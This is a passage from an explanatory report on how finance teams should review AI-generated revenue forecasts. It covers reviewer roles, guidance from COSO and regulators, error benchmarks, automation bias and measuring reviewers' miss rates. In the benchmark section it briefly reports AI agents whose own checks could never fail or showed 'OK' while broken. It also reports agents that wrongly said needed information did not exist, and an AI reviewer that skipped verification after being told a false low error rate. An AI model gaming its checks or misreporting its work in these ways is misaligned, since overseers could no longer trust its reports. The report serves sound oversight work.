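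Next, the past revenue fed into the model must match the revenue in the company's ledger. If the ledger shows $89.4 million for January to March and the model used $91.1 million, the reviewer has to explain the $1.7 million difference before going further. Perhaps the model's data omitted refunds. The product and regional forecasts should also add up to the company total, and any figure that came from bookings should have been converted to revenue.

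The reviewer then tests whether the main drivers are plausible. The instrument maker's draft assumes that 40% of its open deals will close. If only 34% of similar deals had closed over the past four quarters, the open deals would bring in $32.3 million at that rate, $5.7 million less than the draft forecasts. The reviewer also looks for customers whose habits have changed. In another of COSO's examples, an accounting team used AI to estimate monthly costs from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the model stopped recording the monthly cost, and staff noticed only when they compared results at the end of the month.

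Finally, the explanation has to match the numbers. Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, describes a report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. Its summary put the world market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion and said that customers had left 30–50% of the points, or $60–100 billion, unused. Later pages put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. A reader could have found the contradiction by comparing the two figures. Ghani argues that companies designed their ordinary reviews to find human mistakes, such as wrong calculations, and not to address the particular risks of AI. This example suggests that some ordinary checks still work well if somebody performs them.

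Invented sources are hard to spot by reading alone. Deloitte's Australian firm partly refunded the government for a report that cited nonexistent works. For every adjustment that could change a decision, the primary reviewer should open the source and confirm that it supports the claim. At the instrument maker, that means reading the hospital group's message and checking the new delivery date, because a link can be well formatted even if the message doesn't exist or gives a different date.

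PwC's *Responsible AI in finance* (2025) gives an example of this kind of review for a sales contract. The AI tool treated two promises to the customer as one, which would have let the company record revenue too early. Managers compared the tool's conclusion with the contract and separated the promises. The person preparing the analysis checked the accounting rules the tool had cited, and a specialist then reviewed the corrected version. All three consulted a source other than the AI's own text, such as the contract or the accounting rules.

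The analyst who runs the agent should not also be the primary reviewer. An analyst who wrote the instructions, chose the data and then approved the result would be reviewing their own work. BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes* advises that when AI assists with a task, the person preparing the work remains responsible for it and the reviewer still performs a meaningful review. In a finance team of only two, one person may have to prepare the forecast and the other perform the primary review, and someone outside the team, such as the CFO, would then need to act as secondary reviewer.

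### What the secondary reviewer asks instead

If the secondary reviewer repeats the primary reviewer's checks on the same evidence, both are likely to miss the same problems. The *AQuA Book* distinguishes verification, which is checking that the analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it suits its intended use. The primary reviewer therefore does most of the verification, and the secondary reviewer concentrates on validation.

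A secondary reviewer looks first at the assumptions that matter most. The primary reviewer has confirmed that 40% of similar deals closed in the past. The vice-president asks whether this quarter's deals really are similar, given that a competitor launched a cheaper instrument in May. A 35% close rate would bring in $4.75 million less from the same $95 million of deals, which is useful to know if the vice-president thinks that rate is possible, even if the forecast stays the same.

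The secondary reviewer looks for missing events using knowledge from outside the forecast, such as a delayed factory move, a legal dispute with a distributor or an acquisition that only a few executives know about. Under *AS 1220*, the second auditor considers the significant risks that the audit team identified and any others that come to light during the second review. A secondary reviewer of forecasts could list the five events most likely to affect the quarter before reading the agent's explanation, then check which ones it covers.

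The vice-president next considers the consequences of using the forecast. Removing the hospital order lowers the instrument maker's range to $90–102 million. If its plan to hire 12 engineers makes sense only above $93 million, the forecast could be sound and still not justify hiring all 12 in July. The vice-president could approve the forecast for monthly spending and recommend that the CFO not yet use it for hiring. The CFO then records the permitted uses with the approval.

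The secondary reviewer also judges the quality of the first review, which is hard to do from a page of ticks. *AS 1220* requires records of the second review that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand. The records must identify the reviewer, the documents reviewed, and either the date of approval or the reasons for refusing it. If the primary reviewer's notes met the same standard, the vice-president could pick two checks, such as the ledger match and the hospital order, and repeat them. If either check fails, the whole forecast goes back.

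Auditing offers some evidence that a second review helps. PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, a study by the regulator's staff, found some improvement in audit quality after the standard for these reviews took effect. Second auditors spent more time on their reviews, but the increase was very small relative to total audit hours. The study cannot show that the standard caused the improvement, and audits, unlike forecasts, mostly concern past events. It does suggest that a second review need not take much time when the first has been thorough.

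### Who can be a reviewer

Both reviewers should be named people, because an approval from "the finance team" leaves nobody to question if the forecast is wrong. Oracle's planning software allows a group to own or review part of a budget, so a company that uses groups should also record which member made the decision. Each reviewer should also have a named deputy who reviews forecasts when they are away.

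Each reviewer needs formal authority to hold back a forecast of the size they review, because being named as a reviewer does not give them that power. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which American banking regulators issued in April, describes "effective challenge" of models. The people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The third condition is easy to neglect in forecasting. A junior analyst may find a $5 million error an hour before the board meeting and still be unable to delay the presentation.

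As well as being familiar with AI, the primary reviewer has to understand the ledger, the pipeline and how a contract becomes revenue. The secondary reviewer should be able to do the primary reviewer's job and also know which decisions depend on the result. *AS 1220* similarly requires second auditors to have the knowledge and competence to lead the audit themselves. The PCAOB has amended several parts of the standard, including the paragraph on competence, effective 15 December 2026.

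Finding reviewers with enough time can be harder than finding reviewers with the other qualifications. If an agent updates 40 regional forecasts every day and each takes 20 minutes to check, the reviews take more than 13 hours a day. In KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), a July account of discussions with corporate controllers and chief accounting officers, some finance leaders said that building a catalogue of AI systems was easier than staffing the team to review them. A company should count its available review hours before it decides how often the agent may produce a new official forecast.

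A reviewer whose bonus depends on the sales target is not independent, because they have a reason to accept a high forecast, or a low one that will be easy to beat. A reviewer who built the model is not independent either, because they have a reason to defend it. COSO recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. The *AQuA Book* requires the analyst and the person who formally checks the analysis to be independent of each other. The Government Analysis Function's draft chapter *Roles and the analytical lifecycle* allows one person to combine several roles on quick or simple work, but never the roles of analyst and checker.

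Reviewers inside a company can rarely be completely independent, since finance staff's pay may depend on meeting guidance. A realistic minimum is that neither reviewer reports to the head of sales, earns commission or helped to build the model. Rotating reviewers also helps. *AS 1220* generally bars a partner who led either of the previous two audits from acting as the second auditor. Similarly, a finance manager promoted from primary to secondary reviewer could wait two forecast cycles before reviewing a forecast that still uses their old assumptions.

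According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the previous banking guidance dealt with independence in detail, covering separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge a model's developers. The new version mentions conflicts of interest more generally and puts the rigour of a model's validation above the structure of the organisation. A large bank with experienced specialists may manage well with that freedom, but a company setting up its first forecast review would probably do better to write the old details into its own rules, because people will be tempted to relax them at the end of a quarter.

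### What COSO and KPMG ask for

COSO released its guidance on 23 February 2026 and treats "judgment, forecasting, and insight generation" as one of eight uses of generative AI. It warns of invented content, outdated sources, forecasts without a sound basis and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its recommendations for this use are unusually close to a working procedure:

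- Require qualified reviewers for all material outputs, and set formal thresholds and responsibilities for signing off decisions.
- Check that sources are complete and current, look for selective use of them, and test how much the result changes when key assumptions change.
- Require citations for all material outputs and record dissent where reviewers disagree.
- Test forecasts on past periods and compare them with a challenger model, a second model that predicts the same figure.
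- Compare forecasts with actual results, investigate large differences and hold independent challenge reviews.

COSO's wording on dissent implies that more than one person may review a forecast, but COSO does not say how many or divide the checks between them. It leaves each company to define "material". It suggests measures such as mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off. A high sign-off rate is weak evidence of careful review by itself, because a reviewer can sign forecasts without reading them.

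Companies can adapt the recommendations. EY overstates the publication's force by describing it as "requiring" evidence of how AI shapes judgements. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) more accurately calls it guidance for companies to tailor, without required controls or a complete list of risks. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* likewise advises against treating it as a prescriptive rulebook.

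The guidance also covers only part of a modern forecasting system. COSO wrote its guidance for generative AI, although it says many of the principles apply to other kinds of AI. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers statistical models but excludes generative and agentic AI, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. An agent that selects and runs a statistical model falls partly under each. A company could apply COSO's advice to the agent's sources and explanations, and the Federal Reserve's guidance to the model's calculations.

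KPMG's *The CFO's Playbook for the Human + AI Workforce* proposes a simpler and broader rule than COSO's, with a named human reviewer for every agent output, including forecasts. It also recommends that critical processes have a named owner who signs off on the results. Reviewing every output closes a gap in COSO's approach, because nobody can avoid review by deciding that an output is immaterial. But KPMG does not set out what the reviewer should check, and a reviewer named on thousands of outputs may provide little assurance. The playbook also predicts that finance teams will automate 80% of their tasks within three years. If they do, either the number of reviewers will have to grow with the agents' output or each review will become shorter.

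KPMG seems to recognise the problem in another publication, *AI's transformative role in financial reporting*, which predicts a gradual move from heavy reliance on human review towards automated controls as confidence in AI grows. The two positions are compatible if a named person is responsible for every output but reads only some of them before use. The company then has to decide which outputs that person reads.

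### Sampling, exceptions and review after release

COSO describes human review as ranging from repeating the AI's work in full to sampling exceptions according to risk. Sampling suits large numbers of similar forecasts. If 50 of 1,000 customer forecasts contain an error and a reviewer checks 50 at random, the reviewer has about a 93% chance of finding at least one error. But the sample will contain only two or three of the bad forecasts on average, so about 47 will go out uncorrected unless finding an error leads to a wider search. Sampling works poorly for the company-wide forecast, which may have only four or twelve official versions a year.

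In exception-only review, software sends a person only the forecasts that break a rule, so a wrong number that looks normal can go unreviewed. If the instrument maker reviewed only changes of more than 5% from the previous forecast, its 4.3% increase from $94 million to $98 million would pass, and nobody would notice the postponed hospital order. Rules based on past errors take even longer to reveal a problem. In COSO's example, a company retrains its sales forecasting model or returns to an earlier version after errors exceed a limit for two periods in a row. With quarterly forecasts, the company could make decisions based on a failing model for six months.

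Reviewing a forecast after release lets people use it sooner, and this can work when they can still reverse the decisions they base on it. For example, a company might use an unreviewed forecast to order parts if the supplier lets it cancel within a week, but it should not use one to justify a three-year lease. Under the banking guidance, banks usually validate a model before first use, but in an urgent case they may use it earlier if they tell the people affected about its limitations and add controls, such as limits on use. A finance team could apply the same conditions to an unreviewed forecast and set a deadline for the review.

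Other tests can reduce the work without a person reading every output. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* describes a framework by controllers and accounting leaders at large public companies that lists four approaches: human review, performance testing, comparison of several models, and monitoring of data for unusual patterns. The last three can run on every forecast, and a reviewer could start with the forecasts where two models differ. However, if both models use the same pipeline data, they will make the same mistake about the hospital order, and comparing them won't reveal it.

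In *AI for ICFR* (2026), Elggren, Qiu and Norton, advisers at the accounting firm Crowe, divide AI uses in financial reporting into risk tiers. Forecasts and fair value estimates are in the highest tier, where a person reviews and approves the output before use. For reconciliations, in the middle tier, people monitor the process and step in on exceptions. Data extraction, in the lowest tier, gets periodic review. The expected evidence also varies by tier, from a reviewer's sign-off or repeated calculation for each item to logs of exceptions and threshold changes.

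For a company-wide revenue forecast, Elggren and colleagues have the better argument, because the forecast is infrequent, depends on judgement, and can contain errors that lead to commitments that are hard to reverse. Their tiers are less useful for an estimate of one small customer's orders, which would also count as forecasting but might affect only a few boxes of parts.

### Matching the level of review to the decision

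A company can solve this by classifying each forecast according to its use and the size of error that would matter. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its effect on the business. The *AQuA Book* gives other reasons for closer checking, including a new method, greater complexity and a decision that depends heavily on one piece of analysis.

The main figure to set is the materiality threshold, the size of error or gap above which a decision could change. At the instrument maker, managers say that a $2 million change in quarterly revenue would alter their hiring plans, so the company uses that figure for its most important internal forecasts. **The levels in this table are an illustration, not a published standard.**

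| Use of the forecast | Possible effect of an error | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas within FP&A | No decision depends on it | "Unreviewed" label; monthly sample |
| Weekly orders of common parts | Under $200,000 | Automatic checks; a person reviews exceptions and a 5% sample |
| Quarterly spending in one region | $200,000 to $2 million | Primary review before release; secondary reviewer samples |
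| Company-wide hiring, leases or board plans | $2 million or more | Both reviews before release; CFO authorises |
| Guidance or promises to lenders | Any amount | Both reviews before release; CFO authorises; company follows its disclosure process |

The review a forecast needs depends as much on its use as on the amount involved. If a regional manager copies a weekly parts forecast into a proposal for a new warehouse, the forecast needs the review required for its new purpose. The company can build some of these review routes into its planning software. Oracle offers approval paths based on named reviewers and on rules with financial limits. KPMG recommends common thresholds across business units, so that two regions do not treat the same risk differently.

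Small forecasts also need a check on their combined effect. Suppose the instrument maker has 30 regional forecasts, each with a possible error of $150,000. Each error is below the $200,000 threshold, but together the forecasts could be wrong by $4.5 million if they all use the same overestimated closing rate. The banking guidance warns about this kind of shared assumption. When the total effect of an assumption shared by several forecasts reaches the threshold, finance should send the assumption to both reviewers, even if the individual forecasts need neither.

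## How often reviewers miss errors, and how to find out

Reviewing a forecast before release works only if reviewers notice its errors. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of a forecast's errors that they fail to find. No experiment found so far has measured it for finance staff reviewing AI revenue forecasts. Companies can still learn a good deal from tests of AI on finance tasks and from experiments on people who check machines' output, and they can measure their own reviewers' miss rates.

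### Errors that look like correct work

The errors that matter most in an AI forecast often leave the total looking normal. Suppose the instrument maker's largest distributor has two customer numbers after a merger. An agent that joins the sales pipeline to the ledger by customer could count a $3 million order under both numbers, which would make the forecast about 3% too high. An old price list or exchange rate could cause a similar error even if every formula were correct.

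Explanations can be wrong even when the figures are right. An agent might cite a marketing campaign that never happened, or credit strong June sales to a new product when customers had ordered early to avoid the August price rise.

Finance teams often report such problems. In a survey for Datarails, a vendor of finance software, 65% of respondents complained of confident answers based on the wrong data, and 56% said that colleagues had received materially different answers from the same prompt and data (Bacudo, 2026, *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds*).

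*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) examined the causes of such errors by having more than 20 AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. Misread instructions caused 44% of the wrong results. For example, some agents paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month. Poor professional judgement caused another 28%, as when an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. Among the Claude and GPT agents, these two causes accounted for 85% of the failures. A reviewer of a strong agent's work will therefore probably find more errors by checking it against the original request than by re-adding the columns.

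The agents' own checks offered little protection. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether it fell between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does. In dozens of workbooks, the overall status could show "OK" while some of the checks it summarized were broken.

Auditors who examined agents' work for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that some agents read only the most obvious document and concluded that the information they needed didn't exist. AI can also repeat one mistake everywhere, according to *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026). If a person mistypes one region's growth rate, a reviewer may notice that it differs from the others, but there is no such difference to notice when an agent applies the same wrong formula to all 40 regions.

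### Error rates on finance and accounting tasks

Recent benchmarks measure different kinds of finance work. Poeltl and colleagues used 101 spreadsheet tasks and graded the numbers as well as qualities such as whether another person could audit the file. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests models on the kind of questions about company filings that a junior analyst would answer. The software company DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 accounting workflows, as described in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. *Finch* (2025) uses 172 workflows drawn from companies' real emails and spreadsheets.

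| Benchmark | Best result |
|---|---|
| Poeltl and colleagues, October 2026 | 16% of spreadsheets passed on accuracy and quality; 59% had the right numbers on medium and harder tasks |
| Vals AI, June 2026 | Under 46% of answers fully right; 23% on financial modelling, with partial credit |
| DualEntry, 2026 | 77.3% accuracy |
| *Finch*, December 2025 | 38.4% of workflows passed |

A company shouldn't treat these failure rates as the error rate of its own forecast. In the spreadsheet test, one wrong answer can fail a whole task. A forecasting team also runs the same process every month, so it can fix recurring faults. Models improve quickly too, so *Finch*'s result from late 2025 is already old. Models do much better on routine work. According to ERP News, those in the DualEntry test scored above 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries. People also make mistakes on such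 tasks. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, a vendor's own test, reports that leading models classified 2,000 transactions more accurately than outsourced accountants.

A small error can also grow if each month's work builds on the last. In a 2025 test covered in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models kept a real software company's books for a simulated year. Their balances were typically within 1% of the human accountants' after the first month, but eventually differed by more than 15%. A rolling forecast that uses its own previous version as an input could accumulate errors in the same way.

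*AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a summary by another vendor, AllMind, reports that professionals' reports had an average forecast error of 17.1%, measured by a variant of MAPE, while AI agents' errors ranged from 17.5% to 27.6%. The share of correct factual claims ranged from 53% to 86%. The agent with the highest-rated report got only about 70% of its claims right, so the quality of the writing is a poor guide to how much checking a report needs.

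### Why people accept a wrong answer

COSO's guidance warns of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an FP&A manager approves an agent's $4 million cut without opening the evidence. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as the hospital group's postponed order, because the machine didn't flag it.

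The newest experiment on this problem used financial documents, but its reviewer was an AI model. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gave a Claude model short briefs that another model had drafted from companies' filings. The reviewer could look up any of nine figures before each brief went to a client. Lijo had put errors into 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer had the correct rate, no wrong figure reached the client. When Lijo gave it a false rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure reached the client in nine.

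The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. A warning to treat the drafter's track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. This result matters for companies that use one AI agent to review another, although Lijo tested only one reviewer model, and that model followed costs written into its prompt. Whether a claim such as "97% accurate" has the same effect on finance staff is untested.

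In another recent experiment, an AI system gave people wrong advice on easy identification tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at the United States Military Academy followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% interval: 4.4–12.1%), and members of the general public did so 18.2% of the time (15.0–21.3%). Training may explain some of the difference, but the groups also differ in other ways.

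An older experiment more closely resembles a primary reviewer checking a reliable system. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with its findings marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but it then missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five (a 16% miss rate), while those checking after the robot found 3.3 (a 34% miss rate).

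Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot group looked less attentively. If that is right, a log showing that a finance manager opened every tab and spent 20 minutes on a forecast would be weak evidence that they read it carefully.

Laboratory results may overstate automation bias among experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing work suited to their field, and studies that found bias among experts doing their real tasks found much weaker effects. Finance managers have more reason to be careful than online workers, but they also have to fit reviews around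 other work.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. Their misses usually overlap, however, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. Let p be each reviewer's miss rate and r the correlation between their misses:

share of errors both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is what independent reviewers would miss together, and the second is the extra overlap. With p at 20%, the results are:

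| Correlation (r) | Errors both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose half the errors are obvious enough that nobody misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors, but both miss 16% of the hard ones, or 8% of all errors, which is a correlation of 0.25. If the reviewers rely on the same evidence, the correlation is higher still.

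The formula assumes that each person checks as carefully as they would alone. Psychologists use the term social loafing for the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Experiments on double checking have found mixed results.

The most recent study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), had people search simulated medical scans for rare targets. When second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, nobody reduced their effort. Pairs found 71% of the targets, and people working alone found 40%. Two people who each independently found 40% would together find about 64%, slightly less than the pairs did.

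In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a partner who seemed highly reliable. They spent 7.0 seconds per image, while first inspectors spent 8.9, though their times did not differ significantly from those of people working alone. When the partner's marks stopped appearing, pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for individuals. The partners never worked together, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

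Earlier studies were less encouraging. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who worked in pairs and expected feedback only on the team's performance each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

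*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports an earlier experiment with 36 people that also found a loss of effort. Participants had 144 chances to check an automated chemical process. People working alone made 112 full checks on average, while people who believed they had a partner made 85. At least one member of each pair checked on 125 occasions, which was not significantly better than one person alone. The paper also describes a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues in which two-person crews made as many errors of commission and omission as individuals.

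Forecast review resembles the less favourable experiments in some ways. Secondary reviewers usually see the primary reviewer's notes, know that a competent colleague has approved the forecast, and have other work to do. Cymek also describes a document-checking experiment in which the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable.

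A second reviewer is still worth having for an important forecast, but the company should not assume that both reviewers will miss only 4% of errors. The secondary reviewer can record their concerns before reading the primary reviewer's notes, and each reviewer should later learn which errors they missed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Writing down an estimate first.** Asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. At the instrument maker, the FP&A manager could record an expected range of $93–97 million before opening the agent's draft. If the draft's baseline were $98 million, the difference would require an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) cautions against assuming that this works equally well in accounting, and warns that compulsory checks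 can become a formality and that people can become attached to a mistaken first view. The record should therefore be brief, and the manager should feel free to abandon the estimate if better evidence contradicts it.

Giving each reviewer different checks is a reasonable way to make them less likely to miss the same errors, but experiments on forecast reviewers haven't measured how much it helps. In related evidence from software development, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the instruction files that guide coding agents. Missing content accounted for 25% of human comments and 5% of AI comments, while formatting accounted for 3% of human comments and 19% of AI comments. When both reviewed the same AI-written file, humans caught a concern that the AI missed in 109 of 139 cases. A finance team could have software compare totals and sources while people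 look for omitted events and doubtful assumptions.

**Limiting workload.** People skip independent checks more often under heavy mental load, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if doing so took extra work, so a reviewer should be able to return a forecast in one step, without filling in a long form. These studies don't establish a safe number of forecasts per day, so a company has to find its own limit by comparing miss rates on busy and quiet days.

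**Showing ranges and evidence.** A range could remind a reviewer that $98 million is uncertain, but none of the experiments described here tested whether ranges help people find errors. The range also has to be accurate. If the instrument maker's 80% ranges contain only five of the last ten results, reviewers will think the forecasts are more certain than they are. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can also increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the hospital group's message is therefore probably more useful than another paragraph of reasoning.

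**Planting errors.** Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans because people often miss things they rarely see. Finance staff could have the same problem as AI drafts improve and real errors become rarer. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025) suggests that companies occasionally insert a wrong AI output to see whether an employee passes it on. It presents no trial results, but planted errors let companies give reviewers individual feedback, which restored the benefit of a second checker in the 2018 experiment.

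### Measuring a miss rate with planted errors

Suppose the instrument maker wants to know how many errors its primary reviewer misses. A finance manager who is not involved in the review prepares copies of 60 regional forecasts and plants one error in each of 30, such as a duplicated order, an old exchange rate or an unsupported explanation. The other 30 contain no planted errors, so the company can also count false alarms. The manager keeps a list of the planted errors and makes sure no test copy can become an approved forecast.

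The reviewer finds 24 of the 30 errors and misses six, an estimated miss rate of 20%. Because the sample is small, the company also needs a range. The Wilson interval is a common choice. Here m is the measured miss rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [m + z²/(2n) ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer misses six of 30 errors, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 10% to 37%. Published tests also have wide intervals. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an AI auditor found 10 of 12 planted software defects, with a 95% interval for the detection rate of 55–95%.

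Putting several errors in one draft saves time but provides less information, because a tired or distracted reviewer may miss all of them. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) planted 24 defects in eight software cases. One AI review method found 22 and another found 14. The difference seemed statistically significant (p = 0.017), but it wasn't after Kwon allowed for defects in the same case being related (p = 0.0625).

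| Instrument maker's test | Errors missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 errors, one per draft | 6 | 20% | 10–37% |
| 30 errors, three per draft | 6 | 20% | About 7–45% |
| 120 errors, one per draft | 24 | 20% | 14–28% |

The middle row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between results within the same draft, which makes 30 errors about as informative as 15 independent ones. The company-wide forecast has too few versions a year for a test of this size, so the company would have to use regional forecasts or altered copies of old company-wide forecasts.

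The measured miss rate depends as much on the difficulty of the planted errors as on the reviewer's skill. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted mistakes into scientific papers, and almost every AI reviewer found more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from another company but only 44–67% of other kinds of error. The instrument maker should model its planted errors on real ones it found after past releases, and report a separate miss rate for each type.

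To measure the value of a second review, both people can check the same test copies without seeing each other's work. Suppose each misses six of 30 errors, and four of those are the same. They then both miss 13% of the errors, or four, whereas independent reviewers would both miss only about one. The earlier formula gives a correlation of about 0.58, though with so few errors that estimate is very rough. The four shared misses may be more useful than the correlation, because they could reveal a check that neither person performs.

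### What checking costs

Datarails surveyed 270 CFOs and other finance leaders at US companies with more than 1,000 employees and at least $100 million in annual revenue. They said their teams spent an average of 26% of the workday, or about two hours, verifying or correcting AI output. For 8% of respondents, checking took more than half of their working time. Only 5% trusted AI to produce board-ready reports without human review.

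These are respondents' estimates from an online survey in July, and all of them already used AI. Bacudo notes that many are considering a "finance operating system". Datarails has a commercial interest in showing that finance teams need better tools. The survey coverage also doesn't include how much time AI saved or how long the same teams spent checking work before they used it, so the 26% doesn't show a net loss of time.

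Review can nevertheless take up much of the time that AI is expected to save. Lijo examined GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. In announcing the test, OpenAI said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. When the time for an expert to review each output and redo the failures was included, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even a perfect model could have made it at most 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still have had to review its work.

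Lijo proposes dividing the time saved per item by the additional errors missed per item. If the instrument maker halves an hour-long review and misses five more errors per 100 forecasts, it saves 30 minutes and misses 0.05 more errors per forecast. Dividing 30 by 0.05 gives 600 minutes, so the change is worthwhile only if the average error takes less than ten hours to correct. A mistake in a weekly order of common parts may take less time than that, but hiring 12 engineers on a wrong forecast would take far more to put right.

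A good record can justify less review, but building one takes many checked drafts. To show with 95% confidence that at most a share q of drafts contain an error, a company needs about 3/q drafts in a row without one. In Lijo's example, checking is no longer worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and showing that takes 352 drafts in a row without an error. The instrument maker could collect that many small customer forecasts in a few weeks, but it produces only four company-wide forecasts a year, so collecting 352 of those would take 88 years.

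## When people change the AI's number: which overrides help and which harm

A reviewer may change an AI forecast even after finding no errors in it. Researchers have studied such overrides for decades, mostly by comparing software's forecasts of product sales, and the versions people approved, with actual sales. On average, the changes help a little or not at all. Lowering a forecast tends to improve it, while raising it often makes it worse.

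### Why people change a forecast that looks correct

The best reason to change the AI's number is private information, which the model never received. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* advises finance managers to look for information that nobody has digitised or can digitise. The hospital group's postponed order was private information until someone entered it in the sales system. If the system already shows the new date and the FP&A manager cuts another $2 million, the company counts the delay twice.

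Distrust of the model is a weaker reason to change its forecast. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice. According to research reviewed by Feddersen (2024) in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, this reluctance grows after people see the algorithm make a mistake, even if the algorithm is still more accurate than they are. Suppose the instrument maker's model was 6% too high for April to June. A manager who remembers that miss may cut the next forecast by 6%, although one miss is little evidence of bias.

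Some people change forecasts to show that they have done their job. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes changes so small that they resembled calling cards. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings changed more of the early forecasts, then accepted the later ones once they felt they had justified the meeting. Workload also matters. According to IESE Business School, managers at the fashion retailer Zara were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's advice when they had too many recommendations to check.

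Reviewers may also change a forecast under pressure. An executive may want it to reach a target, or sales leaders may want it to match the figure they committed to. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) cites a study of a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought company politics influenced their forecasts. A reviewer under pressure can usually find a respectable business reason for the change, so the motive is hard for others to see.

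### Sixty thousand forecasts at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known field study. It covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software produced sales forecasts for individual products, and people then adjusted some of them. The adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, smaller ones often did harm, and increases were much less likely to help than cuts.

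The 2006 paper, an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. This table covers the three manufacturers. A change went in the right direction if the person raised the forecast and sales came in above the software's original forecast, or lowered it and sales came in below the original. "Small" and "large" changes are those below and above the median size.

| | Increases | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
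| Number of changes | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error (MAPE) before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Small changes in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Large changes in the right direction | 74% | 79% |

Fildes and Goodwin report that together these changes reduced MAPE by 3.6 percentage points, a modest gain. It combines a 20-point improvement where people cut the forecast with a 10-point loss where they raised it. They add that banning increases would have raised the gain to over 20 points, but that seems to count only the forecasts people cut. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about nine points.

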